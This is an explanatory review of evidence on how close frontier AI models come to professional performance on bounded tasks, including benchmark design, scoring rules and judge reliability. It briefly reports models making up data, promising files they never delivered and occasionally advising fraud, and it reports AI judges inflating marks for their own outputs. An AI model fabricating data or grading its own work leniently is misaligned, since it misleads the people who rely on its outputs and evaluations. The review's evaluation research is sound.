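# How close frontier AI models are to expert performance on routine, well-bounded tasks, and why observers disagree about the evidence

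## What is the claim about AI and routine expert work?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. In late 2026, the leading ones are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They are large language models, which are programs that learned from large amounts of text, and now images, to produce answers, documents and code on request. People increasingly give them desk work of the kind accountants, lawyers and analysts do, and researchers have built many tests to compare the results with the professionals' own work.

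Those tests best support a narrow claim, that on routine, well-bounded tasks the best models now produce work that professionals judge comparable to their own. The most direct support comes from GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI published in 2025. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. Expert judges then compared a model's output with a human's and chose the one they preferred. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that as of February 2026 the top model won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%. The judges therefore considered the model's work at least as good as the professional's about three times in four.

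The claim does not cover whole jobs, unsolved problems, or work that no one checks. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, arguing that models have passed expert baselines on "bounded, well-specified, evaluable" tasks, while people are still better at staying reliable over long stretches of work, handling genuine novelty and knowing when they are wrong. Much of their evidence dates from 2025, and the part about novelty is the most outdated. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Success at routine work does not show whether a model can solve new problems.

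### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

Most of the relevant tests involve agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as files, a browser or a code interpreter. A scaffold (some papers write "harness") is the software around the model that gives it those tools, sets its time limits and keeps the steps going. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another or with people.

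*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests agents on 160 tasks about ten invented companies, each at the close of a month. The agent receives a short request like one a manager might send, and has 91 tools for reading documents, running code and posting entries in accounting software. The scaffold shows the model everything that has happened so far, the model picks a tool, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model sends a message that calls no tool, which counts as the final answer. A second model marks that answer against a rubric of about 14 separate requirements per task, each either met or not met.

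The scaffold's effect on scores seems to vary. Brand and Burnham suspect that awkward scaffolds have made models look weaker than they are on some benchmarks. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models through two scaffolds and found that the average score changed by only 1.2 percentage points.

A score from early 2026 is a poor guide to what the best models could do by the end of the year. On APEX-Agents, a related benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, the top score in February 2026 was 30%. *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard of Mercor, which runs both tests, later showed a newer model at 75.5%. The later figure comes from a revised version of the test, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

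### Routine and well-bounded

The word "routine" has a technical sense in labour economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) set out to explain why demand for educated workers rose as computers spread. They defined a task as routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. They classed record-keeping and calculation as routine, and legal writing, medical diagnosis and managing people as nonroutine, because nobody understood the rules for doing the latter well enough to program them. Nonroutine tasks in this sense are not necessarily difficult, since they also include reading a scrawled handwritten cheque, which most adults can do easily.

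The 2003 definition was also a forecast of which tasks computers would take over, and that forecast is now out of date. A language model drafts a contract using patterns it learned from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote, so a computer can attempt a task even if no one has written rules for it. The definition still works as a description of routine tasks, whose steps follow rules that someone could write down and which recur in much the same form.

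A well-bounded task has a stated goal, comes with all the materials it needs and has a clear end point. GDPval tasks fit this description closely. Brand and Burnham note that each one puts the relevant information into a single prompt and its attached files, with no back-and-forth to work out what the client wants, and that ordinary office work is much messier. Autor and colleagues gave an early hint of why this might help a machine in a footnote crediting the economist Herbert Simon with the observation that control over the environment can substitute for flexibility. A robot that could never operate on a cluttered street may work well on an orderly factory floor. A clear brief with the right files attached plausibly reduces a language model's need for flexibility in a similar way.

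A task can easily have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a law firm partner gives a junior colleague a contract and the leading cases, and asks for a five-page research memo by Friday on whether a clause is enforceable. That task is well-bounded, but legal writing is one of the standard examples of nonroutine work. An office worker who handles a regular client's requests, such as for a copy of an invoice, a later payment date, or an explanation of a charge, is doing routine work, because written rules cover nearly all of it. But the work isn't well-bounded, because nobody has stated a goal beyond keeping the client content, half of the facts are in old emails or a colleague's memory, and there is no end point.

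The claim needs both "routine" and "well-bounded", because a clear brief alone does not seem to be enough for AI to match professionals. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), researchers had 24 agents build financial models (spreadsheets that project a company's finances) for a fixed set of 48 tasks. Before scoring anything, they sorted the requirements into mechanical construction and judgment. All 24 agents passed a larger share of the mechanical requirements than of the judgment ones. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed 93% of the mechanical requirements and 78% of the judgment ones. Its overall score of 53.4 was above the student average of 43.2 but below the scores of all 12 senior analysts, the lowest of which was 83.8.

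### The month-end close and the rest of the accountant's job

At the end of each month, an accountant "closes the books" so that managers can rely on the company's records. Benchek and colleagues divide their close tasks into four kinds. Reconciliation means matching two records and explaining any differences. Data entry means posting bills, invoices and other transactions. Variance analysis compares the month's figures with the budget or with earlier months. Schedules and accruals put costs and income into the period where they belong, even if the cash moves later. Most of this work follows written accounting rules. The month is over, the records exist, and the close is finished when the accounts agree and someone has explained the exceptions.

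The close is about as good a case for the claim as office work provides, yet the best model in July 2026, again Claude Fable 5, met only 56.4% of the rubric requirements. That figure probably understates how an agent would do on an ordinary month, because the builders chose material on which three earlier models had scored low. In one of their worked examples, an agent running Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, had to check how a law firm had recorded costs that it paid on behalf of clients. The agent matched the firm's ledgers correctly and caught $2,950 of mislabelled items. But it missed the main error, which was that the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that settled how to treat them. It met 11 of the 24 requirements.

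Economists distinguish tasks from jobs. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person is responsible for, and a machine can take over some of them without eliminating the job. Autor and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over much of bank tellers' work although they could not verify signatures or chat while counting out money. Something similar may be happening in accounting, where AI is taking over the sorting of transactions while accountants move to other work, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business in its account of research on 277 accountants and 79 firms.

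Accountants do a good deal of work beyond the month-end file. *APEX-Accounting* leaves out tax, audit, and every task that needs a human partway through. Its builders acknowledge that excluding tasks that need a human removes a skill staff accountants use constantly, which is knowing when to ask a question instead of proceeding on an assumption.

A tax case in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark built around incomplete instructions, shows another gap. A client named Anna had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent answered correctly that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. A competent adviser would also have told her, without being asked, that she would stop meeting that requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter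 a great deal if the sale were delayed. The agent left this out.

Even when an AI's work is mostly correct, a reviewer still has to find the errors. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), an agent given eight audit tasks earned about 93% of the available partial credit on average, but its pass rate under strict marking was 50%. The researchers concluded that such work is not usable without professional review, though the agents in their study were considerably faster than auditors.

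Models can also do well on some work that is broader than a single bounded task. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), researchers put people in the AI agent's role in a simulated organisation, gave them an AI assistant, and scored their workdays against a list of checks. In one study, the people met 58.7% of the checks, while the two best models, working alone on the same tasks, met 93.7% and 89.3%. A simulated workday is much broader than a single well-defined assignment, though still much narrower than a year in a job.

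### The jagged frontier

A model that can do seven hours of professional work often cannot do things that people find easier. This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier", a term from Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports their experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 (then the strongest model available), and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On a business problem chosen to be outside those abilities, 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. Both kinds of task resembled the consultants' normal work,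 and the consultants could not easily tell which tasks were within the model's abilities.

AI models have improved greatly since GPT-4, which is long obsolete, but their abilities are still uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but also a test of reading analogue clocks in which the top model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), a study of 23 models, every model added small numbers without error, but they had trouble counting the zeros in a large grid.

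Difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to difficulty for models. A rank correlation roughly measures how well the two match, from +1 if people and models find the same categories of task hard in the same order to −1 if the order is exactly reversed. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories of simple question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found among the easiest. This figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of +0.52 across 19 combinations of text task and language. People and models therefore seem to share some difficulties on ordinary text, but the link weakens or even reverses when tasks involve images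 or counting. For example, seeing an agent reconcile a difficult ledger tells an accountant rather little about whether it can read a crumpled receipt.

Informed observers interpret this uneven record in three ways. Some think progress is overstated because the tests favour self-contained tasks, which suit models, and omit much of what employers pay people to do. Others think it is underrated because scores go out of date within months, while people remember a few absurd failures for longer. A third group sees steady improvement, with each generation of models doing somewhat more than the last, and attributes the apparent leaps and stalls mostly to how people notice progress.

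## What counts as expert-level performance?

Two sound studies can test the same model on similar work and reach different conclusions about whether it performs at expert level. The answer depends on whom the researchers compared the model with, how those people worked, what standard the work had to meet and who judged it.

### The people in the comparison

A well-known definition comes from the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades AI systems by how they would rank among adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate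 and fluent in English.

That restriction makes a large difference. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 adults are accountants, and a model closes a company's books better than ten of the accountants and all 980 of the other adults. The model is then at the 50th percentile of accountants but the 99th percentile of adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, proposes the broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. This suits the paper's aim of measuring general abilities such as memory and attention, but applied to accounting, it would make an average accountant look exceptional.

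Even "skilled adults" covers a wide range, from someone who qualified last month to someone with thirty years' experience. In the financial-modelling study described earlier, the best agent scored above the student average but below every senior analyst, so whether it outperformed people depended on which group it was compared with.

Calculating a percentile also requires many people to do the same task, but most studies of professional work have only one or a few people do each task. These studies usually report how often judges prefer the model's work to a professional's. If the better professional always won such comparisons, someone at the 90th percentile would beat a randomly chosen colleague about 90% of the time, and someone at the median would win half the time. A model that wins half its comparisons is therefore probably closer to DeepMind's "Competent" level than to its "Expert"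 level, unless the professionals were an elite group.

Some studies instead use the best person's performance as the standard. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as its baseline. A baseline chosen this way rises with the number of attempts. The best of n randomly chosen people is, on average, at the n/(n + 1) point of the group they are drawn from, which is the 67th percentile for two people and the 75th for three.

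### Working conditions

The quality of a human baseline depends on the conditions in which people produced it. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined two language-understanding benchmarks on which models had overtaken people. On most tasks in one of them, SuperGLUE, people had answered only a sample of the questions given to models, in one case 3%. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, where people got about 18% of the answers wrong, the pay was unknown. These tests are now obsolete and many of the people were online crowdworkers, but a study of professionals could easily repeat the same faults.

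Pay may affect human performance less than one would expect. *ChatBench* (2025) ran two pilots in which people answered maths questions, one with rewards for correct answers and one without. Average accuracy was higher with rewards in 19 of 27 comparisons, but only slightly. This result may not carry over to long professional tasks, which probably depend more on motivation than short maths questions do.

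*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires researchers to report at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. It also suggests extra time, relevant tools and strong incentives to get people's best performance, and warns that a poorly prepared human sample can make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. *TasteVal* follows much of this advice. Its organisers paid 24 researchers to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They set fixed limits on time and computing power and provided a coding agent to run the experiments, but did not let the researchers use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results.

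Fair test conditions often differ from normal working conditions. Burnell and colleagues want people and models to have the same instructions, answer format and tools. But an accountant at work has last year's files, colleagues to ask and, increasingly, an AI assistant, so equal conditions may be worse for the accountant than normal ones. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools, suggesting that it may depend on the task. They point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be rather uninformative, because real drivers have them. Equal conditions are better for comparing abilities, but an employer deciding whether to hand work to a model needs to know how its staff perform with everything they normally use.

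### Wins, ties and losses

Researchers also have to decide what counts as good work. They can ask judges which of two pieces they prefer, ask whether a client would accept the model's work (as in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects), mark the work against a rubric, or ask whether someone could use it without edits. These standards can give different results. A client might accept work that is worse than a professional's, and a judge might prefer the better of two unusable drafts. *GDPval* asked additional experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

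The treatment of ties matters too. Suppose judges make 100 comparisons, preferring the model's work in 45, the professional's in 40, and neither in 15. If W, T and L are the numbers of wins, ties and losses for the model, the result could be any of the following:

| Scoring rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | W / (W + T + L) | 45% |
| Wins plus ties | (W + T) / (W + T + L) | 60% |
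| Ties count as half | (W + T/2) / (W + T + L) | 52.5% |
| Ties left out | W / (W + L) | 52.9% |

A headline writer could truthfully report either that the model beat professionals less than half the time or that it matched or beat them in most cases. The 60% figure is particularly easy to misread, because 50% is not the break-even point under that rule. A model exactly as good as the professionals, with the same number of ties, would score 57.5%. Counting each tie as half a win always puts break-even at 50%, so that score is the easiest to interpret. With only 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the 52.5% is about nine points either way, so this model might be slightly better or slightly worse than the professionals.

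Brand and Burnham prefer wins plus ties, arguing that some tasks leave little room to improve on a professional's work. The choice of measure can change how far apart models seem. In February 2026, two versions of GPT-5.2 were three points apart on GDPval by wins plus ties, but ten points apart by wins alone.

### Partial credit and complete answers

Rubrics raise a similar problem. A marker can give partial credit for the share of requirements met, or count only answers that meet every requirement. Suppose each task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently. Its average partial credit is 90%, but it meets all ten requirements on only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of tasks. To meet all ten on 90% of tasks, it would have to meet each requirement about 99% of the time.

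Real mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose each task has ten requirements. A model that met every requirement on nine tasks out of ten and none on the last would get 90% partial credit, with 90% of its answers complete. A model that missed one requirement on every task would get the same partial credit with no complete answers. Partial credit alone is therefore a poor guide to how often someone could use the work as it stands.

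*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest study to report both scores for business analysis. Its benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions in 18 disciplines, based on 238 business school cases, which are descriptions of a company's situation that students analyse in class. One question asks for the value of a luxury carmaker when it first sells shares, and another asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who works badly with others. Each model received the whole case and one question, had no tools and could not ask for clarification. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answer against a rubric based on the instructor's solution.

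| Model | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The rubrics had about 14 requirements per question on average. If misses were independent, a model with 88% partial credit would give complete answers to about one question in six. The best models did so for about half, so their misses seem to be concentrated in certain questions. Results also varied by field. On average, the three models in the main comparison (all but Fable 5) gave complete answers to 82.5% of the questions in decision analysis but only 25.8% of those in operations and service management.

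The scoring rule also affects how fast models appear to improve. In the roughly two years between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, the partial-credit score rose by about a third, from 63.9% to 87.2%, while the share of complete answers more than tripled, from 13.2% to 47.6%.

Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often the better measure of quality on open-ended questions, where a good answer need not contain everything in the instructor's solution. They describe the models' answers as strong drafts that still need review. This seems right for a strategy memo that a manager will rework anyway, but less convincing for a valuation, where one missed liability can make the whole answer wrong. Their rubrics do not penalise false statements about matters outside the listed requirements, so an answer that meets every requirement may still contain errors.

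The benchmark grades answers against an instructor's solution, not other people's answers, so its scores cannot show how the models compare with people. A score of 88% might be ordinary for a good student or better than most consultants could manage in the same time.

### A task built to defeat models

Benchmark builders often look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes cannot show further progress. The builders of the accounting benchmark described earlier did this. Brand and Burnham report that the builders of APEX-Agents used AI models to help make its tasks harder, and say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

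The definitions above can give odd results if professionals also fail most of these tasks. Suppose researchers collect 100 tax problems that current models get wrong and give them to qualified tax advisers. A typical adviser solves 10, and only one in ten solves more than 20. A new model that solves 25 performs at "Expert" level on these problems by DeepMind's percentile rule, yet a client who relied on it would get wrong answers to three-quarters of them. An older model that solves none ranks below the typical adviser, partly because the researchers excluded problems that models could solve but not those that advisers could.

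Skilled people can fail often on real benchmarks. The research organisation METR recruited skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the study's longer tasks. A model that failed about half the time on those tasks would therefore match these professionals.

Good baseline practice helps with part of this problem. If the researchers report that the tax advisers had two hours and no reference books, readers can see that the low scores may reflect the conditions more than the difficulty of the tasks. But reporting the conditions doesn't make the tasks representative. Declerck and colleagues warn that tasks aimed at the weaknesses of particular models can give too much weight to rare events. They also found errors and ambiguities in the answer keys of established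 benchmarks. When most professionals fail a question, researchers should check whether the official answer is right.

Morris and colleagues ask for tests based on tasks that people value in real life, which would probably rule out a set of tasks chosen only because models fail them. Their percentile rule works reasonably well on representative tasks, but it only ranks performers, so a claim about routine work also needs the plain success rate.

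### Human judges

Experts often disagree about which work is better. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement as one minus the difference between two experts' verdicts. Agreement averaged 70.8%, whereas random verdicts would give roughly 50%.

This much disagreement can make a model look closer to professionals than it is. If one piece of work in each comparison were truly better, and each judge independently recognised it 82% of the time, two judges would agree on about 70% of comparisons. A model would then win 18% of the time even if its work were always worse, and only 82% of the time if its work were always better. Some disagreement, however, reflects different priorities rather than error, since one lawyer may value brevity and another completeness.

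Agreement is also imperfect when experts mark separate requirements. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, reports a kappa of 0.59 between experts. Ratings of overall quality can be much less consistent. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI answers to management problems, and the average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.16. But nearly all the answers received high marks, which left little variation for the experts to agree on.

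An average can hide the items on which people disagree most. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted items from three benchmarks by how much human raters agreed. For every criterion studied, more than a third of the items had only partial or low consensus.

Presentation influences judges too. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for formatting faults, the share of comparisons it won rose by five percentage points. Before this change, more than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares. A client would also object to those, so a preference for clean documents is partly a fair judgment of quality. Brand and Burnham worry that experts may reward attractive work without considering whether it would serve a paying customer. The comparisons may not have been fully blind either, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok's name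 occasionally appeared in its output.

### AI judges

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a model as the judge. Each GDPval comparison took experts over an hour on average. On average, model judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. On PRBench, two of the three AI judges reached a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, slightly above the experts' agreement with one another. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

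Even when agreement rates are similar, AI judges can be consistently more lenient or stricter than human experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the stricter of two independent clinicians judged that 52% of a sample of 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately, while four AI judges put the share 14 to 32 percentage points higher. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that AI judges were stricter than human experts about whether an answer met a requirement. Researchers therefore need to check the direction of the error for each judge and type of task.

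Formatting also seems to sway AI judges more than it sways people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers in which one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, which is a large gap, though from a small sample.

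A preference for model-written text is the more serious problem when AI judges compare models with people. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the results for five models. All five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. The models did not clearly favour their own writing over that of other models, as the estimated difference of 1.9 percentage points was too small to distinguish from zero in this data. If this taste extends to professional documents, an AI judge would overstate how often models beat people, and using a judge from a different company would not solve the problem. However, the five models are now old, and product descriptions are very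 different from professional documents such as audit memos.

Other work does find that models favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested models as judges on requirements that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, so that it was clear which outputs had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed requirement as met when the output was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective requirements, the bias shifted models' scores by up to ten points. A majority vote among several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

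These findings are easier to reconcile if self-preference comes largely from familiar style and from beliefs about who wrote something. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Their preference for their own selections disappeared when they did not know who had made each one. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding who wrote a text should therefore reduce self-preference, although judges may still favour a familiar style.

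To test their automated judge, Patel and colleagues had small models from three companies mark the same answers. All three put the tested models in the same overall order, which makes the ranking fairly trustworthy, but all three could still have been too lenient. Patel and colleagues also compared the automated marks with those of three people who had experience grading business school work. On the ten answers that all three people marked, the correlation was 0.54, which is moderate agreement on a very small sample. The ranking of the models on BusinessCaseBench is therefore more certain than their scores, and a claim to have reached expert level depends on the scores.

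## How do the best models compare with professionals on bounded tasks?

GDPval compares models directly with professionals in a wide range of occupations. Mercor, a company that sells training and test data to AI developers, has published narrower tests in accounting, investment banking, consulting and law. In the direct comparisons, the best models now do at least as well as the professionals. Their scores against experts' written requirements are less impressive, but they rose quickly during 2026.

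### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, among occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital, chose those with the highest total pay in each sector. The 44 occupations range from accountants to film editors, and the people in them earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on work they had done in their jobs. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives examples, such as replying to an unhappy customer who wants to return a purchase and checking purchase orders for inconsistent prices.

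Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product. The average time is about seven hours, but a few very long tasks raise it, and half of the tasks in the full set took four hours or less.

OpenAI made 220 of the 1,320 tasks public, five for each occupation, and the main results come from these. The researchers ran each model three times on every task, and three experts from the relevant occupation judged each result after seeing the request, the files and the unlabeled competing products. This gives 1,980 comparisons per model, but comparisons on the same task tend to have similar results, so the margin of error on a score near 50% is between two and seven percentage points.

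The design probably helps the professionals in one way, because the person who made the human version also wrote the request and so knew exactly what it meant. It also helps the models. The tasks leave out work that depends on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. The prompts also supply context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them and removed some of that context.

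### From 14% to 85%

The share of comparisons that the leading model won or tied has risen about sixfold since GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Model | Results reported | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The GPT-4o figure comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. TechRadar gives 12.4%, possibly because ties were treated differently. The 74% comes from Brand and Burnham's review. The latest score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version of the top model, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard version. Gaps of two or three points are too small to mean much.

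Counting ties as successes raises GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, but judges still preferred the experienced professional's work in only about 15% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 almost certainly won more often than it lost on these tasks, because otherwise at least about 70% of the comparisons would have to be ties, and the top model in February tied only 14%.

There may not be much room left above that score, given how often the experts on GDPval disagree with one another.

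GDPval's results call for some caution because OpenAI built the test, published the results and sells the model at the top of the table. It is reassuring that OpenAI's original paper ranked a competitor's model first. Epoch AI also publishes GDPval scores, but it takes them from the public leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

The latest score against human work appears to date from April 2026. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, include several other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Judging from other tests, the strongest models of late 2026 are probably better at these tasks than GPT-5.5.

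### Rankings that leave people out

Many newer models have a score on GDPval-AA, which is easy to mistake for the original GDPval. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA on OpenAI's public tasks. An AI judge compares one model's work with another model's, and the firm converts the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GDPval-AA as an additional evaluation, outside the firm's main index.

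Under Elo, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all such predictions unchanged, so a rating only shows how a model compares with others in the group. Because the group doesn't include professionals' work, even a first or last place ranking doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than accountants.

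There are practical reasons for leaving people out. Using expert judges for every new model would be slow and expensive. The public release that Patwardhan and colleagues describe contains only requests and reference files, so outside testers would not automatically have the professionals' work to compare with.

Mercor produces its own GDPval score by running 213 of the public tasks and having an AI judge mark the results, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3% on this version, which is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 84.9% because the two scores measure different things. Claude Opus 5.5 scores lower, at 75.8%, on 132 tasks that Mercor wrote to extend the benchmark, perhaps because those tasks are harder.

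### How models lose

The best published analysis of why models lose to professionals covers models from 2025, so it is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how common those mistakes are today. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the judges' written reasons for preferring the professional's work. The most common reason Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they didn't provide, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly on formatting. All four sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

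In the severity ratings described earlier, experts called only about 3% of GPT-5's losses "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, that would be a little under 2% of everything it produced. In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better.

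Results also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* lists win rates for Claude Opus 4.1 of 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5 won 36% on Excel files. GPT-5 was ahead of Claude on plain text, but every model had a low win rate.

Language models do worst on plain text, which seems odd. The Decoder suspects that neat layout and attractive graphics win over judges even when the content is no better. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than other tasks, so they may be harder for models. Showing judges the same content in plain and polished versions would help separate these explanations.

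### The cost of checking

Working alone, GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professionals and 474 times cheaper. These figures are of little use to an employer, because someone has to check the work and redo whatever is not good enough. The professionals took 404 minutes on average to complete a public task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's version.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore worked out what happens if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result falls short. The expected time is:

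model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is the share of results that are good enough, which the researchers estimated with the model's win rate. For GPT-5, w was 0.39 and the model took about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional would be only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the professional slower.

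Better models speed up the work, but review time limits the gain. If w rose to 0.85 and nothing else changed, the work would go about 2.3 times as fast. A model that never failed would make it only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Once models are this good, speeding up the review saves more time than improving the drafts further.

The calculation ignores catastrophic mistakes that get past the reviewer. But it also understates the benefit of using a model, because it assumes that a professional throws away every losing draft, although many were usable, and leaves out the time offices spend reviewing human work.

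### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) measures how often professionals and models get the answer right, whereas GDPval measures which work judges prefer. Barton reports that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, to do simplified versions of four month-end close tasks from its APEX-Accounting benchmark. For each task, the accountant had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and produce a table of results.

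Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but models working alone got perfect scores, which left no room for improvement. The study instead compares the models with accountants who worked without AI.

| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | About 37% on average, ranging from 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
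| Cost per requirement met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

The best models overtook the accountants on these tasks recently. GPT-4o scored close to zero, but OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Some cheaper models still score below the accountants.

The accountants' low average largely reflects how the tasks were designed. The task builders originally wrote them to defeat AI models, and added realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that depended on one another, so someone who overlooked one number could lose most of the points. An accountant who misses an unpaid bill, for example, might also get total expenses and profit wrong. The builders had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The average fell within that range, which suggests that the participants were not unusually careless.

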